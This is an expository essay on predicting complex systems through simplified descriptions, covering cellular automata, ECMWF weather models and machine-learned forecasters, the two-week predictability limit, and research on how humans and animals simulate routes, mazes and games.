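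The number 240 is a poor measure of how useful the descriptions are. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be universal, and its predictable description carries almost no information. The pattern 01010 can be present at the start, but Rule 110 never produces it. If a block of five cells counts as black when it is 01010 and as white otherwise, every block is white from the first coarse step onwards. The forecast is always right, but it only rules out a pattern that could not arise anyway. Israeli and Goldenfeld add "however trivial" when they call this description predictable.

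They also found richer descriptions of Rule 110. With blocks of 12 cells, they could remove 1,131 of the 4,096 patterns without losing anything that affects long-run behavior. But a description that keeps everything important about a universal system is still universal, so making it smaller doesn't make it easier to predict.

A better example is a universal automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Čulik, which has 14 states per cell. The designer is free to choose part of its rule table, and one choice gives it a coarse description in four colours that never change. From this description, an observer can predict where three kinds of lasting structure will be, but cannot see the more complicated activity. So a system that can perform any computation may have some features that are easy to forecast, though they may not be the ones a forecaster wants.

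### From particles to heat

Gases and solids offer more useful coarse descriptions than Rule 110 does. Averages of a particle system over larger and larger regions may follow a smooth equation, called the system's *continuum limit*. The cellular automaton version of Fredkin and Toffoli's billiard-ball computer is universal, but Moore and Nordahl point out that its continuum limit is the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out and is easy to solve.

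The heat equation is linear, so different temperature patterns evolve independently and one can add up the results. Any starting pattern is a sum of regular ripples. In time t, a ripple of wavelength L fades by the factor

e^(−4π²Dt/L²)

where D measures how fast heat spreads through the material. A ripple twice as long takes four times as long to fade. To find the temperature at a later time, a forecaster multiplies each ripple by its factor and adds them up, and this takes as much work for a second ahead as for a year ahead.

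A fast method for predicting the particles in a lattice gas would also give a fast method for predicting their averages, since one could convert the averages into particles, predict those and average again. But the averages can be easy to predict even if the particles are hard, so proving that predicting a lattice gas is P-complete does not prove that the fluid it imitates is hard to predict. Moore and Nordahl share the common intuition that there is no shortcut for predicting turbulence, but they say their theorem doesn't establish this.

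### When the lost detail matters

For Rule 146, the exact condition guarantees that the detail discarded by the coarse model never affects the colours of the blocks, for any starting row and at any later time. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small segment of a starting row without changing the colour of its block. The difference spread through the automaton without limit, but the colours of the blocks stayed the same.

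The guarantee covers only questions about the colours of blocks. The coarse model cannot recover the colour of a particular cell, which requires the original row. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore distinguish *irrelevant* detail, whose effects die out after a few steps, from *relevant* detail, which affects the original system but not the chosen description. Their forecast for Rule 146 is so simple because it drops relevant detail. What a forecaster can safely ignore depends partly on the system, which permits only some descriptions, and partly on what the forecaster wants to know.

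The objection is much stronger for models that satisfy the condition only approximately. Israeli and Goldenfeld could check every pattern in a small block, but nobody can check every arrangement of the molecules in a room. Physicists usually choose averages by experience and derive the equations using approximations whose errors they often cannot bound. Two states with the same averages may later have slightly different ones, and if the coarse dynamics is chaotic, the difference grows.

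A single particle in a lattice gas can affect the gas on a large scale. The gates can split a signal into two copies, and a designer can split each copy again, so after twenty rounds one particle could affect the paths of about a million others. Two gases that start with the same density everywhere could then end up with visibly different densities. A gas with a random start is very unlikely to contain such an arrangement of gates, which is why the heat equation works for an ordinary piece of metal. Computers, however, are built so that tiny differences have large effects, so the heat equation can predict how a laptop will warm up but not what it will print.

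## Weather forecasting: detail, speed and the two-week limit

In 1975 the new European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) rented time on a CDC 6600, once the fastest computer in the world. According to ECMWF's *The critical role of high-performance computing in medium-range weather forecasting*, a ten-day forecast would have taken this machine twelve days, or about 0.83 times real-time speed. The next machine, the Cray-1, could produce the forecast in five hours, which is 48 times real-time speed. ECMWF issued its first operational forecast in August 1979.

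Leaving out detail is riskier for weather forecasters than for astronomers. Storms barely affect the Earth's orbit, but a thunderstorm can change nearby winds, which can later change the weather a continent away. Weather models are approximate coarse descriptions, because the detail they leave out affects the result.

### Grids, time steps and rules of thumb

A numerical weather model covers the globe with a grid of columns and divides each column into stacked cells. Its state is the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure in every cell, and its dynamics are the equations for a fluid on a rotating planet. The computer uses the current values in each cell and its neighbours to calculate that cell's values a few minutes later, then repeats the process for the next step.

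Nobody can measure every cell, so forecasters estimate the starting state. They take a recent forecast and adjust it to fit the observations that satellites, balloons and ground stations have made over several hours. Waiting for late observations would improve the estimate but delay the forecast. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, the main forecasts therefore start from an analysis with an early cut-off. The time this work takes is part of the preparation time d in the inequality d + T/r < T. In 1979, d also included the time the UK Meteorological Office took to copy the observations to magnetic tape and send them over by car.

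A thunderstorm can fit inside a single cell, which makes it too small for the model to simulate directly. The model instead uses a *parametrisation*, a rule of thumb that estimates the storm's average effect from the values in the cell. If warm, moist air lies under cold air, for example, the rule moves heat and moisture upwards and produces rain. In ECMWF's model, this approach tended to leave showers where they had formed, whereas real ones drift inland from the coast. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) describes a correction that moves much of this rain to another part of the model, where the wind can carry it and it can evaporate. The new version came into use in May 2026.

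In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained when a rule of this kind is likely to work. Small eddies near the ground adjust to a new wind pattern within a few hours, so the current wind largely determines their effect. Large eddies may need a day or two, and by then the wind has usually changed again. Their effect depends on past winds as well as present ones, so a rule based on the present wind alone fails the condition for exact coarse-graining.

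### The price of detail

Halving the distance between columns puts four times as many columns on the same area. The time steps normally have to be halved too, or air could cross too many cells in one step and the calculation would become inaccurate or break down. The computer therefore has about 4 × 2 = 8 times as much work, and its speed ratio falls to an eighth. A ratio of 48 becomes 6, and halving the spacing again brings it to 0.75, which is too slow to be useful. Lorenz put the increase in work at perhaps tenfold for each halving.

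ECMWF reports that its model once had 19 layers and columns 208 km apart. It now has 137 layers and columns 9 km apart, and the Centre runs 51 versions of each forecast. By the rule above, the finer grid multiplies the work by about 12,000. The extra layers multiply it by 7 and the extra versions by 51, so the total work is about 4.5 million times greater.

ECMWF's present computer is 28 million times as powerful as the Cray-1. Slides by Treiber (2024), *ECMWF Bologna Data Centre's High-Performance-Computing Facility*, show that about a quarter of its capacity goes to ECMWF's own time-critical work, equivalent to 7 million Cray-1s. This comparison is rough because it ignores longer forecasts and more elaborate physics, but it suggests that ECMWF has used most of its extra computing power for detail and repetition, and much less for finishing sooner.

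Storing each number with about 7 digits instead of 16 greatly reduces the computation a weather model needs, with almost no loss of accuracy. ECMWF used the freed capacity to add layers to its model. Balsamo (2023) shows that going from 91 to 137 layers would have increased the ensemble's computation by more than half. With the shorter numbers, the 137-layer ensemble needed about an eighth less computation than the original 91-layer one.

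The Centre makes its longer forecasts less detailed by using a coarser grid. ECMWF's *IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions* describes a daily set of 101 forecasts that run to day 46 on a 36 km grid. Another set of 51 forecasts runs to day 15 on a 9 km grid. A grid four times as coarse needs about a sixty-fourth of the computing per simulated day, so the longer set needs only about a tenth of the computing of the shorter one, even though it covers six times as many simulated days.

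### Fifty-one forecasts at once

A set of forecasts like this is called an *ensemble*. One of ECMWF's 51 versions uses the best estimate of the starting state and the standard parametrisations, and the other 50 vary both slightly. If it rains in Vienna at noon in 30 of the 51, the forecaster can put the chance of rain at about 60 per cent. Astronomers estimate the chance that Mercury will hit Venus in much the same way, by counting the simulations in which it does.

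ECMWF runs the ensemble four times a day, and the runs that start from midnight and noon data forecast 15 days ahead. A 15-day forecast needs a speed ratio above 30 to finish before the next one begins twelve hours later. In practice it has to be faster, because users want it much sooner. According to ECMWF's *Minutes matter*, the targets for delivering the most urgent products are measured in minutes.

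### Models that skip the steps

A physics-based model with ten-minute steps needs 1,440 steps for a ten-day forecast. A machine-learned model can take far fewer. It is a neural network N that turns the state at time t directly into the state some hours later:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecasts in six-hour steps, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Huawei's Pangu-Weather can take 24-hour steps and needs only ten. The networks learn from about 40 years of *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Training takes a lot of computing, but it happens before anyone needs a forecast. Treiber puts the training time for a 2024 version of the AIFS, ECMWF's own learned system, at about a week on 64 graphics processors.

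Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, give enough detail to estimate how fast such a model runs. They used a version of GraphCast with a grid spacing of one degree, about 110 km at the equator, and ran it repeatedly for periods of 2 to 32 days, which adds up to 6,850 days of simulated weather for each starting date. One graphics processor finished this in about four hours, including the time it spent tracing errors backwards through the network. The model therefore ran at least 40,000 times faster than the weather it simulated. The coarse grid accounts for part of this speed, since by the cube rule a physics-based model would also run about 1,800 times faster at 110 km than at 9 km.

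Learned models are also accurate. In July 2025, ECMWF began running a 51-member AIFS ensemble alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF (2025) reported that the learned ensemble beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent, although it used a coarser grid. A second version followed in May 2026, and ECMWF (2026) found that it forecast waves and snow cover better than the physics-based system did. Physics-based models are still necessary because they help produce the training data and starting states for learned models.

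### What the learned models lose

Many of these networks learn by minimising the squared error of their predictions, which favours blurred forecasts. Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast of 10 mm for one town and none for the other has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, an average of 100. A forecast of 5 mm for both towns always has a total of 50, so it scores better even though it describes something that will not happen. GraphCast blurs less than most, and Vonich and Hakim cite a finding that its ten-day forecasts contain only 7 per cent less variation than the real atmosphere.

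Learned models have a more serious weakness with rare extremes. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which these models failed to forecast extremes beyond anything in their training data. One found that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events. But a network can learn from similar events elsewhere, so a record for one place may not be new to it.

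Learned models also lack the fastest kind of error growth. In a physics-based model, a tiny difference between two starting states grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and the smaller it is, the faster it grows at first. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested learned models at the usual step lengths and found that small differences grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) examined four recent models that produce ensembles. Errors spread to larger scales, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of very small errors poorly.

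Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this gap is a major reason learned models forecast so well. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so the network learns their average effect without the rapid error growth they cause. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour network, in which small errors grew much faster.

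That comparison alone doesn't prove the point, because a network that runs 24 times a day also has more chances to add its own errors. The team's experiments with an artificial system of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones are more informative, because the team could vary the step length and the amount of detail separately. Networks given only the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted those variables about seven times more accurately than networks given all the variables at short intervals. Without the fast variables, shortening the steps did not bring back the rapid error growth.

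The same team trained networks to run the weather backwards, and these were skilful up to 6.5 days into the past. Physics-based models fail badly at this because friction and mixing erase small differences as time runs forwards, so tiny errors grow rapidly in reverse. The networks' success is another sign that they describe a smoother system than the real atmosphere. This smoothness helps them predict next week's large-scale weather, but it makes them a doubtful guide to how far ahead the atmosphere is predictable.

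### Where the two weeks came from

The two-week limit goes back to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, they ran early global models from slightly different starting states and measured how quickly the results separated. They found that the differences doubled in five days, and estimated a limit of about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

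An error that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks. By the horizon formula, each halving of the starting error would add five days to the forecast. A doubling time alone therefore sets no final limit, and forecasters with good enough instruments could in principle forecast the weather months ahead.

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that they could not. Small features change faster than large ones, so errors in them also grow faster and then spread to larger features. He estimated that individual clouds are predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

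Suppose errors in features 500 km wide take four days to spoil the forecast of features 1,000 km wide. If forecasters measure the 500 km features perfectly but miss the 250 km ones, they gain the time those errors take to move up one size, say two days. Measuring the 250 km features as well gains one more day, then half a day, and so on. The total is

4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 8 days

however fine the measurements become. For the planets, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount to the horizon. In Lorenz's atmosphere, each improvement adds less than the one before.

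Lorenz gave a more realistic version in 1975, in which small-scale errors reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After about a day, they have caused larger-scale errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind, which then double every three days. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue that this fixed limit is what Lorenz meant by the butterfly effect. In ordinary chaos, by contrast, a smaller starting error always allows a longer forecast.

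Lorenz warned that his assumptions could not be rigorously defended. His 1969 model lacked friction and the process by which temperature contrasts between the tropics and the poles feed storms. *Exploring the Origin* compares the two-week limit to Moore's law, describing it as a reasonable extrapolation from 1960s models rather than fundamental physics. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that large-scale errors may often limit storm forecasts, so forecasters may be able to improve these forecasts without measuring every small gust.

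### Later estimates

More detailed models have moved the limit only a little. Falko Judt of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran two 20-day simulations on a 4 km grid, with starting temperatures that differed by about a thousandth of a degree. Hosansky (2019) reports in *Confronting the unpredictable* that the simulations stayed close for six days, but after 17 days one was no help in predicting the other. Vonich and Hakim cite a later experiment of this kind that put the limit in the tropics at more than 20 days.

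Fuqing Zhang and colleagues at Penn State estimated in 2019 that a tenfold reduction in starting errors would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* puts the gain at four or five days beyond the nine or ten then possible. With Charney's five-day doubling time, the same reduction would have added almost 17 days, so the smaller gain fits Lorenz's argument. But all these experiments compare a model with itself, so their results depend on how accurately the model reproduces error growth at small scales.

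Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth avoided that assumption and reached a much higher figure. According to Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?*, they calculated that sunlight takes about 129 days to replace all the energy in the atmosphere. Sunlight brings in random quantum-scale disturbances, so they argue that no information about the starting state can survive a complete replacement. The 129 days is an upper bound, and the calculation doesn't show that any forecast could come close to it.

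### Starting states found with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit more directly, using real weather instead of a second simulation. They ran GraphCast from the standard reanalysis for 732 starting times, at midnight and noon on every day of 2020, and compared each forecast with the actual weather. They then traced the error back through the network to find which changes to the starting state would reduce it, made small changes and repeated these steps. They first fitted two days of weather, then extended the period in three-day steps to 14 days.

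After ten days, the mean squared error was 86 per cent lower on average, and at least 77 per cent lower in every case. Since this measure squares the errors, a typical error shrank by about 63 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, the arithmetic was more precise and the fit covered up to 32 days. In these cases, the forecast pressure pattern about 5 km above the ground still had statistically significant skill after 33 days. It met a common standard for a useful forecast, a correlation of 0.6 with the real pattern, for 27.5 days.

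The changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in a starting state. On average they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other evidence suggests the reanalysis makes this circulation too weak. Vonich and Hakim also checked that blurring did not explain the gain, and got similar results with a second reanalysis for twelve cases. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly, in which case the atmosphere would be predictable for much longer than two weeks.

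But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. To find the 32-day starting state for 1 January, Vonich and Hakim needed the weather up to 2 February. The preparation time d was as long as the forecast, so the forecast could not have been ready before the weather it predicted at any speed ratio. The experiment shows that good starting states exist for GraphCast, but Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone can find them in time. Adding the average correction to every starting state lowered the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. The corrections also changed substantially within a day or two, so one day's correction would be of limited help the next day.

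The 33 days are also less surprising than they sound, because all but the last day fell within the period used to choose the starting state. The 14-day fits are more informative because they kept some advantage until about day 30, but this does not necessarily contradict the two-week limit. Their starting states were chosen with hindsight, so those forecasts stayed close to the real weather until day 14 and then behaved rather like ordinary forecasts only a few days old.

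Vonich and Hakim also ran Pangu-Weather from the new starting states, which tested whether the states were closer to the real atmosphere or merely suited GraphCast. The new states reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21 per cent, on day 4, when they reduced GraphCast's by 62 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the corrected information, but much of GraphCast's improvement seems to come from starting states that compensate for its own errors.

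### A better start or a better fit

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a more favourable interpretation of the result, arguing that the two-week limit applies to the full state of the atmosphere and that slow, large-scale patterns can remain predictable for longer. If so, other learned models should be able to forecast about as far ahead with optimised starting states. That is plausible, but nobody had yet tried it with a model other than GraphCast.

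The strongest doubts come from Vonich and Hakim's own follow-up in November, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). They left the starting state unchanged and instead adjusted GraphCast separately for each of 36 dates. The adjustment used about 90,000 numbers, equal to 0.25 per cent of the network's parameters, and also cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent. Since adjusting the model can reduce the error as much as adjusting the starting state, a better forecast from an adjusted starting state does not by itself show that the original state was wrong.

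Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather as a check. The computer could change the starting state only if the change improved both models' forecasts. Any other improvement had to come from adjusting GraphCast itself. Without this check, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 79 per cent and Pangu-Weather's by 14 per cent. With it, the reductions were 31 and 21 per cent. These smaller corrections are more likely to be real, although both models could share the same mistakes. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they cannot clearly separate meaningful corrections from overfitting.

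### Forecasts beyond two weeks

Forecasters can already predict beyond two weeks if they accept less detail. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts removes much of the unpredictable detail, and Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that such averages keep some skill for about 23 days. Whether a season will be warmer or wetter than usual depends partly on things that change more slowly than the air. Lorenz's main example was sea surface temperature, which influences the weather above it for months.

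Even a forecast that looks far ahead is likely to be right if it is vague enough. Lorenz thought that a forecaster who predicted that the next ice age would not begin within a century would almost surely be right.

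## People planning a route or predicting a falling ball

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, which lets them try out several actions and choose the best one before acting. A weather service can run its model on a supercomputer, but someone looking for a way through a cluttered kitchen has only a few seconds and a memory that holds a handful of objects at once. Their mental model therefore has to be quick and leave out most of the kitchen.

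### Routes replayed at high speed

The best measurements of speed come from rats. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in order. Later, while the rat rests or sleeps, the same cells sometimes fire in the same order again. Neuroscientists call this *replay*, and they can work out the route from the cells that fire. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* says a replay typically lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds, about 20 times faster than the original run.

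Replay can also combine separate experiences. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes rats that always ran from the central arm of a maze into the left or the right arm. Some of their replays went from the left arm to the right, a shortcut the rats had never taken. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, reviews evidence that when a rat pauses at a fork, its place cells fire as if it were moving ahead along the possible paths. These sweeps closely match where the rat goes next. This looks much like what Craik had in mind.

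However, the factor of 20 applies to only some replays. In *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*, Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) examined 25,844 short bursts of hippocampal activity in ten rats, using a method that could also detect slow replays. Only 17 per cent of the bursts included the fast, continuous movement that earlier studies had looked for. The most common type, 42 per cent of the bursts they could classify, progressed at roughly the speed of a real rat. But these slow replays typically lasted 73 milliseconds, long enough to cover only about one centimetre at the rats' median running speed of 17 centimetres per second. A replay that covers so little distance can hardly preview a route, though it might help the rat recall what it knows about a place.

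In *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats*, Forli, Fan and colleagues (2025) recorded six fruit bats as they foraged. Replays lasted about 0.36 seconds whether the flight had taken 2.15 seconds or 3.85 seconds, so they ran about 6 times as fast as the short flights and about 11 times as fast as the long ones. On longer flights each place cell covered a longer stretch, and roughly the same number of cells represented the whole route. The bats' maps were therefore coarser for longer routes, much as ECMWF's grid is coarser for its longer forecasts. The bats probably weren't usually planning their next flight, because only 11 per cent of the forward replays occurred close to take-off on the replayed route, in both place and time.

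### The pace of human imagination

Brain recordings in people show similar sequences. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the steps are 40 to 200 milliseconds apart. Newer analyses have found a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per imagined state, which is probably closer to the conscious experience of planning. Nobody yet knows whether the two processes have different functions.

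Imagining one's own movements in detail may save no time. In *Action Representation in Patients with Bilateral Vestibular Impairments*, the healthy volunteers took about as long to imagine walking and drawing tasks as to perform them, roughly 10 to 14 seconds. *Differential temporal dynamics in motor imagery shaped by agent type* calls this match a widely reported finding, but *Time for actions in lucid dreams* cites some studies in which people imagined movements faster than they made them and others in which they were slower. In one, people with a 25-kilogram weight on their backs took about 30 per cent longer to imagine a walk.

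A weather forecast with a speed ratio of 1 would be worthless, because it would finish no earlier than the weather it predicts. A walker can stand still until the plan is ready, so even a slow simulation can prevent a wrong turn. People can also skip steps in the simulation. Somebody who plans a two-hour walk in one minute has a speed ratio of 120, and must have skipped nearly all of them.

Speed helps much less when there are many alternatives to consider. K options at each of N decisions produce Kᴺ possible sequences. Three options and ten decisions give 59,049 sequences, which pass through 88,572 different points in the tree of choices. A planner would need 59 minutes to imagine every point at 40 milliseconds each, and almost 20 hours at 800 milliseconds each.

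### Planning with fewer obstacles

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) proposed in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* that people simplify a problem before solving it. Researchers had mostly assumed that people represent the whole problem and save effort only by searching fewer sequences of actions. The paper begins with Jorge Luis Borges's story of mapmakers whose perfect map is useless because it is as big as the country. A useful map leaves out details the traveller doesn't need.

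Ho and colleagues call a simplified version of a task a *construal*. In a maze, a construal c is the set of obstacles that the planner takes into account. Its value is

value of c = U(π_c) − |c|

where π_c is the best plan for a maze that contains only those obstacles, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the construal. The planner can ignore an obstacle while planning, but the dot will still bump into it.

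In a hypothetical maze, a northern corridor would take 6 steps and a southern one takes 10, but obstacle A blocks the northern corridor. Obstacles B and C stand in corners, away from both corridors. A planner moves a dot through the maze and loses one point per step. If the planner ignores A, the dot goes north and pushes against A forever. Ho and colleagues give each step 1 per cent less weight than the one before, which limits this loss to about 100 points.

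| Obstacles in the construal | Planned route | Score in the real maze | Cost of the construal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | North | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A | South | −10 | 1 | −11 |
| B and C | North | −100 | 2 | −102 |
| A, B and C | South | −10 | 3 | −13 |

The best construal contains only A. Including B and C would make it more complex without changing the plan. A is worth including, even though the dot never goes near it, because A is the reason for going south.

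In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes on an 11 × 11 grid, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ratings were higher for obstacles that a planner should include according to the theory. But an obstacle's distance from the path a person had taken predicted the ratings even better, so people might just have noticed the obstacles they passed.

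Ho and colleagues therefore designed four mazes with obstacles like A, which mattered to the plan but lay far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared from the screen at the first move, so people had to plan in advance. Afterwards, 78 of them saw two positions for an obstacle and had to pick the correct one. This time the theory predicted their memory better than any of ten alternatives, including distance from the path.

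Two control groups helped separate the effects of planning from those of looking and moving. One group looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, but was only waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of markers along a path that an earlier participant had taken. What these two groups remembered did not fully account for what the planners remembered, so planning itself had made some obstacles more memorable.

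*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same theory to driving. A driver who wants to overtake could represent only the car in front, but might then hit a car in the passing lane, so including the second car is worth the extra effort.

### The cost of choosing what to leave out

Seven obstacles allow 2⁷ = 128 different construals, and 20 would allow more than a million. To find the best construal, Ho and colleagues had a computer plan a route for every one and test each plan in the full maze. They did not suggest that people do this, and left open how people find a good construal.

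Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that this is a serious difficulty. To establish that B is irrelevant, a planner has to check the plan against a maze that contains B. Judging a construal exactly therefore requires a simulation with every object in it, so the planner might as well have used the full maze from the start. The search for a simplification adds to the preparation time d in the inequality d + T/r < T, and it can easily take longer than the simplified simulation saves.

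Weather services avoid this by choosing their grids and rules of thumb long before they need a particular forecast. People, and AI agents that plan inside learned world models, can also learn from experience which details usually matter. But Chen and colleagues argue that such lessons don't transfer easily to unfamiliar tasks. Settling for a rough answer may not help either, because even approximate answers to many common problems of statistical inference can take an impractical amount of computing, as Davis notes in *Rational representations of uncertainty*. Davis recommends choosing the representation and the method of calculation together, since a method that is slow with one representation may be fast with another.

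### Adding objects as the simulation reaches them

Chen and colleagues propose that people don't choose a construal in advance. In their *just-in-time* model, the planner builds one during a single simulation:

1. The planner starts with only the dot, the goal and the central walls that every maze has, and works out a route.
2. Before each imagined step, the planner checks the real maze for an obstacle in the way.
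3. If there is one, the planner adds it to memory and works out a new route from that point.
4. The planner gradually forgets obstacles that have not mattered for a while.

In the small maze, the planner imagines going north, runs into A, adds it to the construal and turns back towards the southern corridor. The planner never considers B or C and doesn't have to compare construals.

The two theories differ if both corridors look equally short. Ho and colleagues' formula includes A in the construal, because a planner who ignores A may choose the blocked corridor. A just-in-time planner who happens to imagine the southern corridor first will reach the goal without ever representing A.

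Chen and colleagues tested both theories on Ho and colleagues' data. They also ran experiments in which people saw a picture of a ball hanging above a field of obstacles and predicted where it would land. The table shows how closely each theory's predictions correlated with people's behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What people did | Just-in-time model | Ho and colleagues' theory |
|---|---|---|
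| Remembered obstacles in a maze | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovered hidden obstacles in the first set of mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovered hidden obstacles in the specially designed mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Remembered obstacles after predicting the ball | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Remembered obstacles chosen to separate the theories | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The maze memory results barely favour either theory, because the two theories' predictions were correlated at 0.95. The differences are much larger when obstacles were hidden until people moved the mouse over them. But this task may give the just-in-time model an advantage, because people had to uncover an obstacle before they could know whether it mattered, whereas Ho and colleagues' formula selects obstacles as if the planner already knew the whole maze.

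The final row is the strongest evidence. In this experiment, 50 people predicted which of five buckets a ball would fall into. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles but would have landed in the same bucket without them. It had only about an even chance of hitting others, but hitting them would change the bucket. Under Ho and colleagues' theory, a planner should ignore the first kind and represent the second. People remembered the first kind better. The just-in-time model predicts this because the ball hits those obstacles in nearly every simulation. Chen and colleagues had fixed the model's settings in the earlier ball experiment, so they did not adjust it to fit this result.

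They also checked whether people simply remembered eye-catching parts of the picture. In one version, a ball that touched a teleporter's entrance reappeared at its exit. Swapping the entrance and the exit hardly changed the picture but sent the ball along a different path. People recalled 69 per cent of the obstacles on the ball's path correctly and did no better than chance on the others.

Chen and colleagues ran computer planners through 40 random mazes to see when just-in-time planning works best. They subtracted points for the length of the route, the number of positions searched and the number of objects represented. The just-in-time planner scored best for most weightings of these penalties, and on average it represented fewer objects than Ho and colleagues' theory required. That theory did better only when there was no penalty for searching and a small one for representing objects.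 Representing the entire maze was best when the penalty for searching was high and the penalty for representing objects was low, probably because a planner that represents every obstacle plans only once, while a just-in-time planner plans again at each new obstacle.

### A few quick games

A planner can also save effort by not looking as far ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied this with more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all new to the players. The games were versions of noughts and crosses with different boards and rules. In some, completing a line lost the game.

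Their model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks only one move ahead when choosing a move, which is what they mean by "flat". It scores each possible move by how much it helps the player's own line and blocks the opponent, then picks one at random, with better moves more likely. To judge whether a game is fair, it plays about six games against itself and counts the results. These simulated games can run to the end, so the model can look many moves ahead even though each simulated player looks only one move ahead.

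In one experiment, 238 people saw only the rules and an empty board, then judged how likely each side was to win. The Intuitive Gamer accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in their average judgements between games. The most any model could achieve was about 82 per cent, because of random differences between people. A model that searched about five moves ahead accounted for only 65 per cent, despite evaluating about 500 times as many positions.

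Another 302 people played 40 of the new games, as well as ordinary noughts and crosses. The Intuitive Gamer predicted their 9,892 moves better than the deeper model did. The Intuitive Gamer fitted less well in noughts and crosses, which people already knew, and in some games where completing a line loses. Near the end of a game, deeper models predicted people's choices about as well as the Intuitive Gamer did, so people may search further ahead when fewer moves remain.

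This shallow thinking produced reasonably accurate judgements. For the 78 games where Collins and colleagues could calculate the result of perfect play, that result accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in people's judgements. Six quick games seem to be enough for a useful first impression, but not for expert play.

### When the missing part matters

Leaving things out can also produce systematic errors. People sometimes rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone, which can never be true. *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* (Bass et al., 2022) attributes such errors to simulations that include only some of the moving objects.

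Suppose a red ball is rolling towards a cup and will probably stop short unless a blue ball hits it from behind. A person asked whether the red ball will reach the cup may leave the blue ball out of their mental simulation and put the chance at 20 per cent. If asked whether the blue ball will knock the red one into the cup, the same person may include the blue ball because the question mentions it, and answer 50 per cent. But the red ball reaches the cup whenever the blue ball knocks it in, so the first answer should have been at least as high as the second.

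Chen and colleagues take a similar lesson from Bass and colleagues, noting that people can overlook a relevant moving object unless something draws their attention to it. Their own model works only if the object to follow is specified at the start.

Stopping early causes a different kind of error. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which the best sequence of choices required accepting a large loss to reach later gains. People considered several branches but dropped those that looked unpromising. This saves a lot of work, but someone who abandons a plan at the first large loss never finds out what comes after it. A just-in-time planner can also miss a better plan, because it stops searching once the first imagined route works.

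Such errors don't prove that people were simulating anything. Critics of simulation theories, including Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2021), have argued that simulating realistic scenes would take too much computation and memory. The just-in-time model is a good answer to the memory objection, since it needs only a few objects at a time. People may still answer some questions about physical events with rules of thumb rather than simulation.

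### From mazes to longer plans

The just-in-time method works well in these experiments partly because the tasks suit it. An obstacle affects the dot or the ball only on contact, so the planner can find everything relevant by checking a small area around the imagined position. The scene also stays in view while people plan, so they can look up a detail instead of remembering it. Chen and colleagues add that nothing else in the scene moves and only a few objects matter.

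Choosing a job is different in all these respects. Whether the job lasts may depend on a competitor's product or a decision in another country, and a person can't see either by looking around the office. Other people also change their plans in response. Collins and colleagues' games have an opponent who reacts, but both players know the rules and can see the whole board. Kuperwajs and colleagues acknowledge that most research on human planning has used tasks of limited complexity, though this has made it much easier to work out what people are doing.

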